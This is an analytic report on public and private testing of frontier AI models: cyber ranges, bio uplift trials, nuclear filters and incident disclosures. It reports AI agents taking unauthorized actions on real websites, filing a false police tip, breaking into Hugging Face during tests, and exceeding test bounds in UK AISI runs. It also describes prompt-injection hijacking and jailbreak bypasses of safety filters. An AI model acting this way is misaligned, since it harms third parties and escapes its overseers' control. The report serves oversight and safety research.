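On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unauthorized actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form or accessing data that a site had restricted. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

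In a Philadelphia case on July 18, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If it had, detectives might have wasted time on it or raised a family's hopes.

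The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, more than 11 weeks later. They called the delay unacceptable. Neither the police nor Anthropic's customers could have noticed, because the tip looked like ordinary junk and came from inside the company.

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its training to make such behavior less likely and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Tests on fake websites, however, are a worse guide to how an agent will behave on real ones. The White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, a congressman had already sought to add containment rules to a pending bill.

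### Customers' and investors' reactions to the break-ins

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on contracts lost because of these incidents. The available evidence suggests that customers mostly stayed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, when it disclosed all four break-ins, was about as high as in the whole first half of the year. Businesses often sign contracts months ahead, so a loss of trust could take longer to show. OpenAI's users also gave a sign of loyalty when they mourned the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November, even though a version of that model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

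Customers may have had good reason to stay. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect their data or how its products worked. When it later tested how readily a model would break into other systems, the instructions and controls that ChatGPT normally uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A bank choosing a chatbot cares about the version it will get, and that version was much safer than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Because customers focus on the version they will get, they put little pressure on a company to be careful in its own laboratory.

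Investors were just as forgiving. They valued OpenAI at $300 billion shortly before the flattering update and at $852 billion about a year later. The Hugging Face attack came after both valuations, so they don't show how investors reacted to it. Investors were also eager to buy Anthropic's shares only six weeks after the October report. Companies this young can grow quickly despite a scandal, so rising valuations don't prove that the failures did no financial harm, but they make it hard to argue that the market punished any company severely.

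### Slow to notice, or slow to act

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o about five days after the update began. X needed about three weeks to restrict Grok. OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests eight days after its agents entered Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after staff first saw agents misbehaving. Claude's January break-in stayed hidden until August.

So OpenAI did act fastest where its own users complained. But whether those users paid seems to have mattered little. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and according to Altman, they got the old version back before paying users did. GPT-4o was also unusually easy to fix, because OpenAI had the previous version ready to switch on.

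The reasons for the longer delays differ. X knew about the images almost from the start, as did anyone who used the site, but took a long time to act. Anthropic was slow to notice its problem but stopped its tests within hours of noticing, without any customer asking it to. The adoption argument assumes that companies want to fix their mistakes, which seems true of Anthropic here and was much less true of X until governments stepped in. OpenAI falls somewhere in between, because some of its employees saw the warning signs but either did not pass them on or did not think them serious enough.

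Customers can speed up both stages. GPT-4o users noticed the model's flattery within days, and OpenAI did not want to lose them. In the Hugging Face case, customers could not speed up either stage because they could not see the tests and had no personal reason to leave.

### What public testers could have caught

Sycophancy is easy to test for. A tester can describe terrible plans to the old and new versions of a model and count how often each version praises them. But government review would have been a poor way to stop this update. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and waiting for officials to check each one could have taken far longer than the five days the fault lasted. It would make more sense for government testers to publish a good test and let developers run it. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its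 launch process.

Grok's fault was even easier to find, since a tester with a few photographs of consenting adults could have discovered it in an afternoon. But xAI could already see what its tool was doing on its own social network, so it would have learned little from another report. A test before the launch would mainly have helped regulators, by giving them evidence earlier and making it harder for the company to claim the results were unexpected. British law already requires something similar, and Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

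Ordinary pre-deployment tests would not have prevented the break-ins, because the break-ins happened during such tests. The OpenAI model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never meant to release, so a government tester that examined only finished products would not have seen it. An inspection of the laboratory might have helped. Inspectors could have asked whether the test computers were cut off from the internet and whether anyone was watching the agents. OpenAI says that its monitoring system, in its current form, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company had not been running its monitors on those tests, and an inspector could have discovered that without understanding how the models work.

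Outsiders can help uncover failures just by asking for records. In August, Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering material to share with METR. But METR is a private evaluator, and Anthropic had chosen to give it access.

Government testers can make the same mistakes as companies. On August 4 the UK institute reported an incident in its own hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. It deserves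 the same credit as the companies for reporting the problem. But a government that wants to test dangerous models needs secure facilities and people to watch the tests as they run, and it should let outsiders inspect them too.

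## Cyber tests by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots. It later gave models puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, had solved 73 percent of them.

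Each puzzle tests one skill, but an attacker may also have to find a target, get past its defenses and work out which data is worth stealing. To test a whole attack, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone.

### How a cyber range works

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having about 20 computers across four connected subnetworks. The builders planted weaknesses that form a path from one end of the network to the other.

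The model starts inside the network, as if an attacker had already broken in, and has to take over the rest. It works as an agent, typing a command, reading what the computer returns and choosing what to try next, without any help. The run ends when the model succeeds or has used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, a full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

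The institute divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, so testers can compare models that never finish by counting the steps each one completes. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

Small differences in reliability matter a lot in such a long attack. A model that has a 95 percent chance of completing each step, and cannot retry, would finish all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent of the time. Real models can go back and try something else, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why a modest improvement can look like a sudden leap on a cyber range.

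The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company. It has no security staff and few defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, someone might disconnect the computer the intruder was using. A successful run therefore shows that a model can carry out every part of an attack, but not that it can do so while people are trying to stop it.

### The UK institute's results in 2026

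In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

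OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the institute's ranges, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

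The institute had meanwhile spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices. They planted no way in for a model to find and knew of none.

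AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 percent, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

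The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before.

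### How much Zero Energy resembles a real company

The institute tested the models without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so a customer can't simply ask ChatGPT to repeat the attack. OpenAI says that when it tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those safeguards would stop many casual criminals. A patient criminal could keep trying, although OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

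Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has less to search but also fewer ways in, because there are no employees who might open a fake invoice.

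The biggest difference is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to notice an intruder and respond. If a real team had a 10 percent chance of spotting the attack each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 20 percent of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 1 percent of the time. The 10 percent figure is invented, and a skilled attacker would try to avoid detection, but the example shows why the newer model's speed may matter more than its lower price.

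Even a 20 percent success rate would be alarming at these prices, because an attacker could try 100 companies for about $17,000 and might get into 20 of them. The institute also regards its results as a minimum, because the models could probably do more than this range required.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous abilities, and "Critical" is its top rating. A model gets this rating in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also gets the rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

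Zero Energy is relevant to the second. The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models qualify. This seems reasonable, although the setup error meant the models did not have to carry out the very start of the attack, and a network without a security team is only partly hardened.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model on November 17, so the published result did not show that the company had understated a danger. The result is more useful for answering people who suspect exaggeration, since a "Critical" rating could look like advertising, as Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview did to some skeptics. The UK institute has no model to sell, so its agreement with OpenAI is stronger evidence than a second announcement from the company would be.

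The institute can also test whether a model tends to misuse its skill. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which the model invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A business choosing an AI agent would want to know about that tendency, so this public test also helps the market work.

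### Comparing Chinese and American models

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily test a Chinese rival's models, but a customer would have good reason to distrust the results. In September 2025 the US center published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so the center could run them on its own computers without DeepSeek's permission.

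The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. In one test, the center hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job for its user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

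A bank's technology chief could use the hijacking result directly, because a hijacked agent would harm the bank itself. The 94 percent figure matters more to everyone else. The DeepSeek model in both tests came out in late May 2025, about ten weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5, so its age may explain part of the gap.

The US government also has an interest in the results. Its Commerce Department both runs the tests and promotes American companies, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the comparison as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The numbers may still be right, but it helps to have another government's results.

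In the summer of 2026, AISI compared Chinese and American models on hacking and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with public weights, performed about as well as leading American models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between the best open models and the best closed ones. In the 2026 comparison, the gap looked wider on The Last Ones, a longer test, than on the shorter tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model.

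The two governments' findings on price differ, but both can be right. The US center found that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The UK institute found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Prices and models had changed between the two tests, and the US center used a small, cheap American model while the UK institute used a large one. Someone who read only the American report might conclude that Chinese models are poor value in general.

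If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, as the UK institute estimates, companies have about that long to fix their systems after a new hacking ability appears in a closed American model. The developer of a closed model can block a criminal's account, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. V4-Pro sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. The institute warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

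### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

Both governments' testers have found weaknesses in American products. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that the US center and the UK institute had reported to them, along with the fixes.

The US center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its customer's behalf. The center's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI model, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

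The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses by changing its software and others by retraining its filters. Anthropic let both governments test the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers got past early versions by disguising requests or planting misleading text. One method worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

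These cases are good evidence against the objection that government testers lack the skill to help. But they come from the companies' own accounts, and a company would be less likely to publicize a report that embarrassed it or that it had ignored.

They also show where the adoption argument is right. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's own customers, so the company had every reason to fix them, and it did so quickly. But it had the same reason before the US center got involved, and had still missed the flaws because it lacked knowledge that outside testers later supplied.

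### What agencies learn from real attacks

A cyber range shows what a model can do, but not what criminals are doing with AI. Developers know some of this because they can monitor their own customers, but they can't see what someone does with a downloaded model, and they may never hear from the victims. Cyber defense agencies hear from victims in many industries, whichever model the attackers used.

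*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NCSC had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts still saw no matching rise in attacks that used such flaws.

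On November 24 the UK cyber agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers connect software meant for authorized security tests to a cheap open model, or to a closed model through an illegal reseller. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

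According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that the attackers used was new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, since an agent can search for a forgotten password all night. Organizations could have prevented nearly all of the attacks by following standard security advice. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though stealthier tools could change that.

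Attackers were doing well with familiar weaknesses and cheap models, so a weakly defended range like The Last Ones was still relevant to many real organizations even though the best models had beaten it. If today's AI tools set off alarms, Zero Energy exaggerates how well they would do against a careful company, because it has no security team to respond.

*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that on December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Power stations and hospitals may have no business relationship with the developer whose model is used to attack them, but the FBI can warn them directly. A developer that noticed an attack first could also warn the target, but only if it knew who the target was.

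The UK institute's test led to a similar warning. On the day the institute published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. A government that tests models and also advises hospitals can quickly turn a result into advice. OpenAI would find that role harder, because it would be telling the public to prepare for dangers from its own product.

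### Could companies and private evaluators run the ranges?

Building or running a cyber range does not require a government. Developers have more computing power than the UK institute and know their own models better, and SpecterOps, a private company, helped build Zero Energy.

Private evaluators already run serious cyber tests. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 problems based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 140 unsolved problems can still be used to measure progress, which makes this a better test in one respect than Zero Energy. The institute expected that range to stay difficult for much longer, but the first models to beat it did so in every completed run, so future models can improve on them there only by being faster or cheaper.

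Private evaluators can also get problems fixed. The biosecurity group SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about two weeks before the UK institute began testing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that one early version rarely refused a type of dangerous request when OpenAI's outer filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request.

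So skill alone can't justify public testers. Private evaluators could even download the Chinese models and publish their own comparisons if someone paid for the work. But they usually lack the agencies' knowledge of real attacks, some of which is secret. A government could share this knowledge with selected evaluators, and it probably should share more. Officials would still need enough expertise to decide which secrets matter for a test and whether the evaluator had used them well. The FAA ran into this problem when it left the review of MCAS to Boeing.

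Private tests also depend on who chooses the evaluator and sets its limits. OpenAI did both for METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face break-in. A public tester answers to the government instead of the company, which is an advantage only if the government wants the tests to happen.

### The dispute over the UK institute's access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request.

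A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown flaws in government computers endangers those computers until someone fixes the flaws. Until then, the fewer people who have the model, the better. The official also said the US should go first "because they're American companies", which has little to do with security.

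Anthropic seems to have complied. It limited its Mythos 5.1 model to American organizations and did not give it to the UK institute. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the lack of access to the new models as the institute's second setback that month. The institute could do little, because developers let it test unreleased models voluntarily.

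On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

OpenAI then gave the institute an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested it from November 10 to 13, four days before the public launch, and published the results two weeks after the launch. This was the most alarming government cyber test so far, and it took place because OpenAI agreed to it and Washington had stopped objecting about a month earlier. If either had refused, the institute could still have tested the public version, but OpenAI's safeguards would have hidden much of what the model could do.

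## Biological, chemical and nuclear tests

Anyone with enough money can test a model's hacking ability by hiring skilled hackers and letting them attack a simulated network. Money is less useful for finding out whether a model would help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, because the government controls some of the knowledge, materials and intelligence that testers need.

### What a developer cannot hire

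US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. A developer could hire a retired weapons designer, but the law would forbid her to tell her colleagues which of a model's answers were right. Even marking an answer wrong could reveal secret information. Private companies can hold such secrets, as do the contractors that run the laboratories where American nuclear weapons are designed, but the government decides which companies see them and how they may use them.

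The law also restricts materials. American laboratories must register with the federal government to keep certain dangerous pathogens, and the people who handle them need federal security clearance. An international treaty lets countries keep only small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective gear. No government may let volunteers try to build a real biological weapon, so public testers, like private ones, have to use harmless substitutes. But government laboratories handle some of the real materials for defensive work, which helps them judge how much a substitute leaves out.

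A developer can see what its users type. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked bad actors from using its models for several purposes, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. An intelligence agency might know that one of those users had bought laboratory equipment or joined a terrorist group. This information helps testers decide what to test, because an amateur and a state weapons program need different kinds of help.

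A company may know little about the people using its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers before April 2026. Anthropic later had an AI model search the contractor chats for harmful biological content. Most of the 1,197 transcripts the model rated high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

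The case for government expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge is secret. Biologists publish most of what they learn, so a developer that hires good biologists can do much more of the biological testing itself.

### A nuclear filter built without sharing secrets

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get them to give dangerous answers. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, an AI system that separates concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

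The agency wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It did not have to explain how a bomb works, and it made sure the list contained nothing too secret for Anthropic's staff to read.

Anthropic, for its part, did not want to hand its customers' conversations to a weapons agency, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented prompts. The agency supplied examples, which Anthropic used to generate more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the agency checked the labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

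The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were dangerous, so a test of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80. The test therefore can't show that the filter's actual false-alarm rate is zero.

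Even a small false-alarm rate matters because so few conversations are dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects come from people who want to build a bomb. A filter with a 2 percent false-alarm rate would probably catch 9 or 10 of them, but it would also flag about 2,000 innocent conversations. Someone would then have to work out which users were dangerous, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

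The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on some of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing them. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, although their prompts were deliberately concerning and a real bomb-maker would try to seem innocent.

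Anthropic had engineers who could build a filter and was willing to pay for one, though few customers would ever notice it. The NNSA supplied the knowledge Anthropic lacked to decide which questions were dangerous.

Anthropic also offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They were free to ignore it, and one that did would probably lose few customers.

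### Three ways to measure uplift

For biology and chemistry, testers mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with a model than without one. The evidence that is easiest to gather comes from question sets. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 percent on biology and 48 percent on chemistry. The best models exceeded the biology score by about 60 percent, which puts them at roughly 61 percent. On questions about fixing failed experiments, they did almost 90 percent better than the experts.

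OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). But experts write these questions and know what to ask. A beginner who has contaminated a sample may not realize it, and so may never ask a question the model could have answered.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model at length and judge how useful it is. Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to explore how it might help with a mass-casualty attack. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights few people in the world could provide. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

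The experts found the model very good at summarizing research from several fields. But it made plans too complicated, sounded equally confident about facts and guesses, and seldom challenged a bad idea. Several thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Anthropic's conclusions about chemical weapons rest on the opinions of only two experts.

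A controlled trial avoids some of these problems by comparing people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. If the organizers assign people to the groups at random and the groups are large enough, a difference in results probably comes from the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so many of them ask people to write a plan instead of carrying one out.

### Two studies of written plans

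Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Mythos Preview. It gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no experience with weapons or defense, 16 hours to write complete instructions for producing a difficult virus already described in published work. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its refusals removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.

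The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. But nobody produced a complete set of instructions, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. In five runs without a human, the model averaged 4.0, so the biologists may have added little to what it could do alone.

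In an earlier trial, ten biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 failures. They may have done better than people using Opus 4.6 because they had four days instead of three. The result could also be chance, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between groups of this size.

The UK institute gave a similar writing task to non-experts. It reports that the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds, a 10 percent success rate in the internet group, for example, would correspond to about 34 percent in the model group, not 47 percent. The institute counts a plan as feasible if it scores at least 5 out of 10, which means that no essential part is missing. It also tried some of the plans in a laboratory.

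Both studies found that models improve people's written plans. The UK result sounds much more alarming, partly because it measures how many beginners reached a minimum standard, while Anthropic counted the mistakes that remained in trained biologists' work. Anthropic also chose its own standard, and could have described the same results as a warning if it had chosen a lower one. The models also differ, since the UK report covers those released up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview.

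The UK AI Security Institute's newest work on biology, published on October 26, 2026, is about open models that work with proteins. The institute found that removing dangerous material from the models' training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. It also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools is less effective.

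### Beginners in a real laboratory

A good plan is much less dangerous if the person who has it can't carry it out. From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, in the largest public trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, using a harmless one. Half had only the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

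Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with one of those tasks, growing human cells, which 69 percent of people with access completed, compared with 55 percent of those without, but this difference could be due to chance. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

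So few people finished that two more successes among the people with models would have put them ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on nearly every step, even when they did not finish. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

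The result surprised people who study these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, taken before the results came out, of 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rate was 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

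*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that using a model greatly helped novices with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Laboratory work seems to be the harder part, at least for beginners. But the UK institute says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in the cell-growing task and did not find one. The institute has not published enough detail to explain the difference.

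Active Site's trial also tested models that are now about 18 months old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have become better at using them. A government or developer that relies on this trial to judge a model in 2027 would be using very old evidence.

### How uncertainty led to stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company did this because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model would.

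One of those tests was a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). A trial that small can't show precisely how much Claude helped, so Anthropic was sensible to set a rule that did not require proof of danger.

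The new safeguards included filters that block dangerous biological requests in real time, and slower, more powerful filters that look for attempts to get around them. Anthropic exempts some users from the filters because a vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that the general public should not get. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it also lacked definitive proof that the product could help a beginner cause severe harm.

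The UK institute's tests suggest that such measures made misuse harder. Its experts got past one leading system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes. With another system, released six months later, they needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new method. They eventually got past the protections of every system they tested, but work that takes experts 7 hours would probably take an amateur far longer.

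These decisions count in the companies' favor, because filters cost money and annoy some legitimate customers. But the industry's testing was uneven. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, listed no human uplift trials of this kind for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of them ran other tests. More companies would probably have run uplift trials if customers had strongly demanded that kind of evidence.

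When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of its best model had strong biology safeguards, and biomedical researchers could apply for the other version. Anthropic therefore judges how dangerous its own model is and chooses which of these researchers get access.

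### What private groups have built

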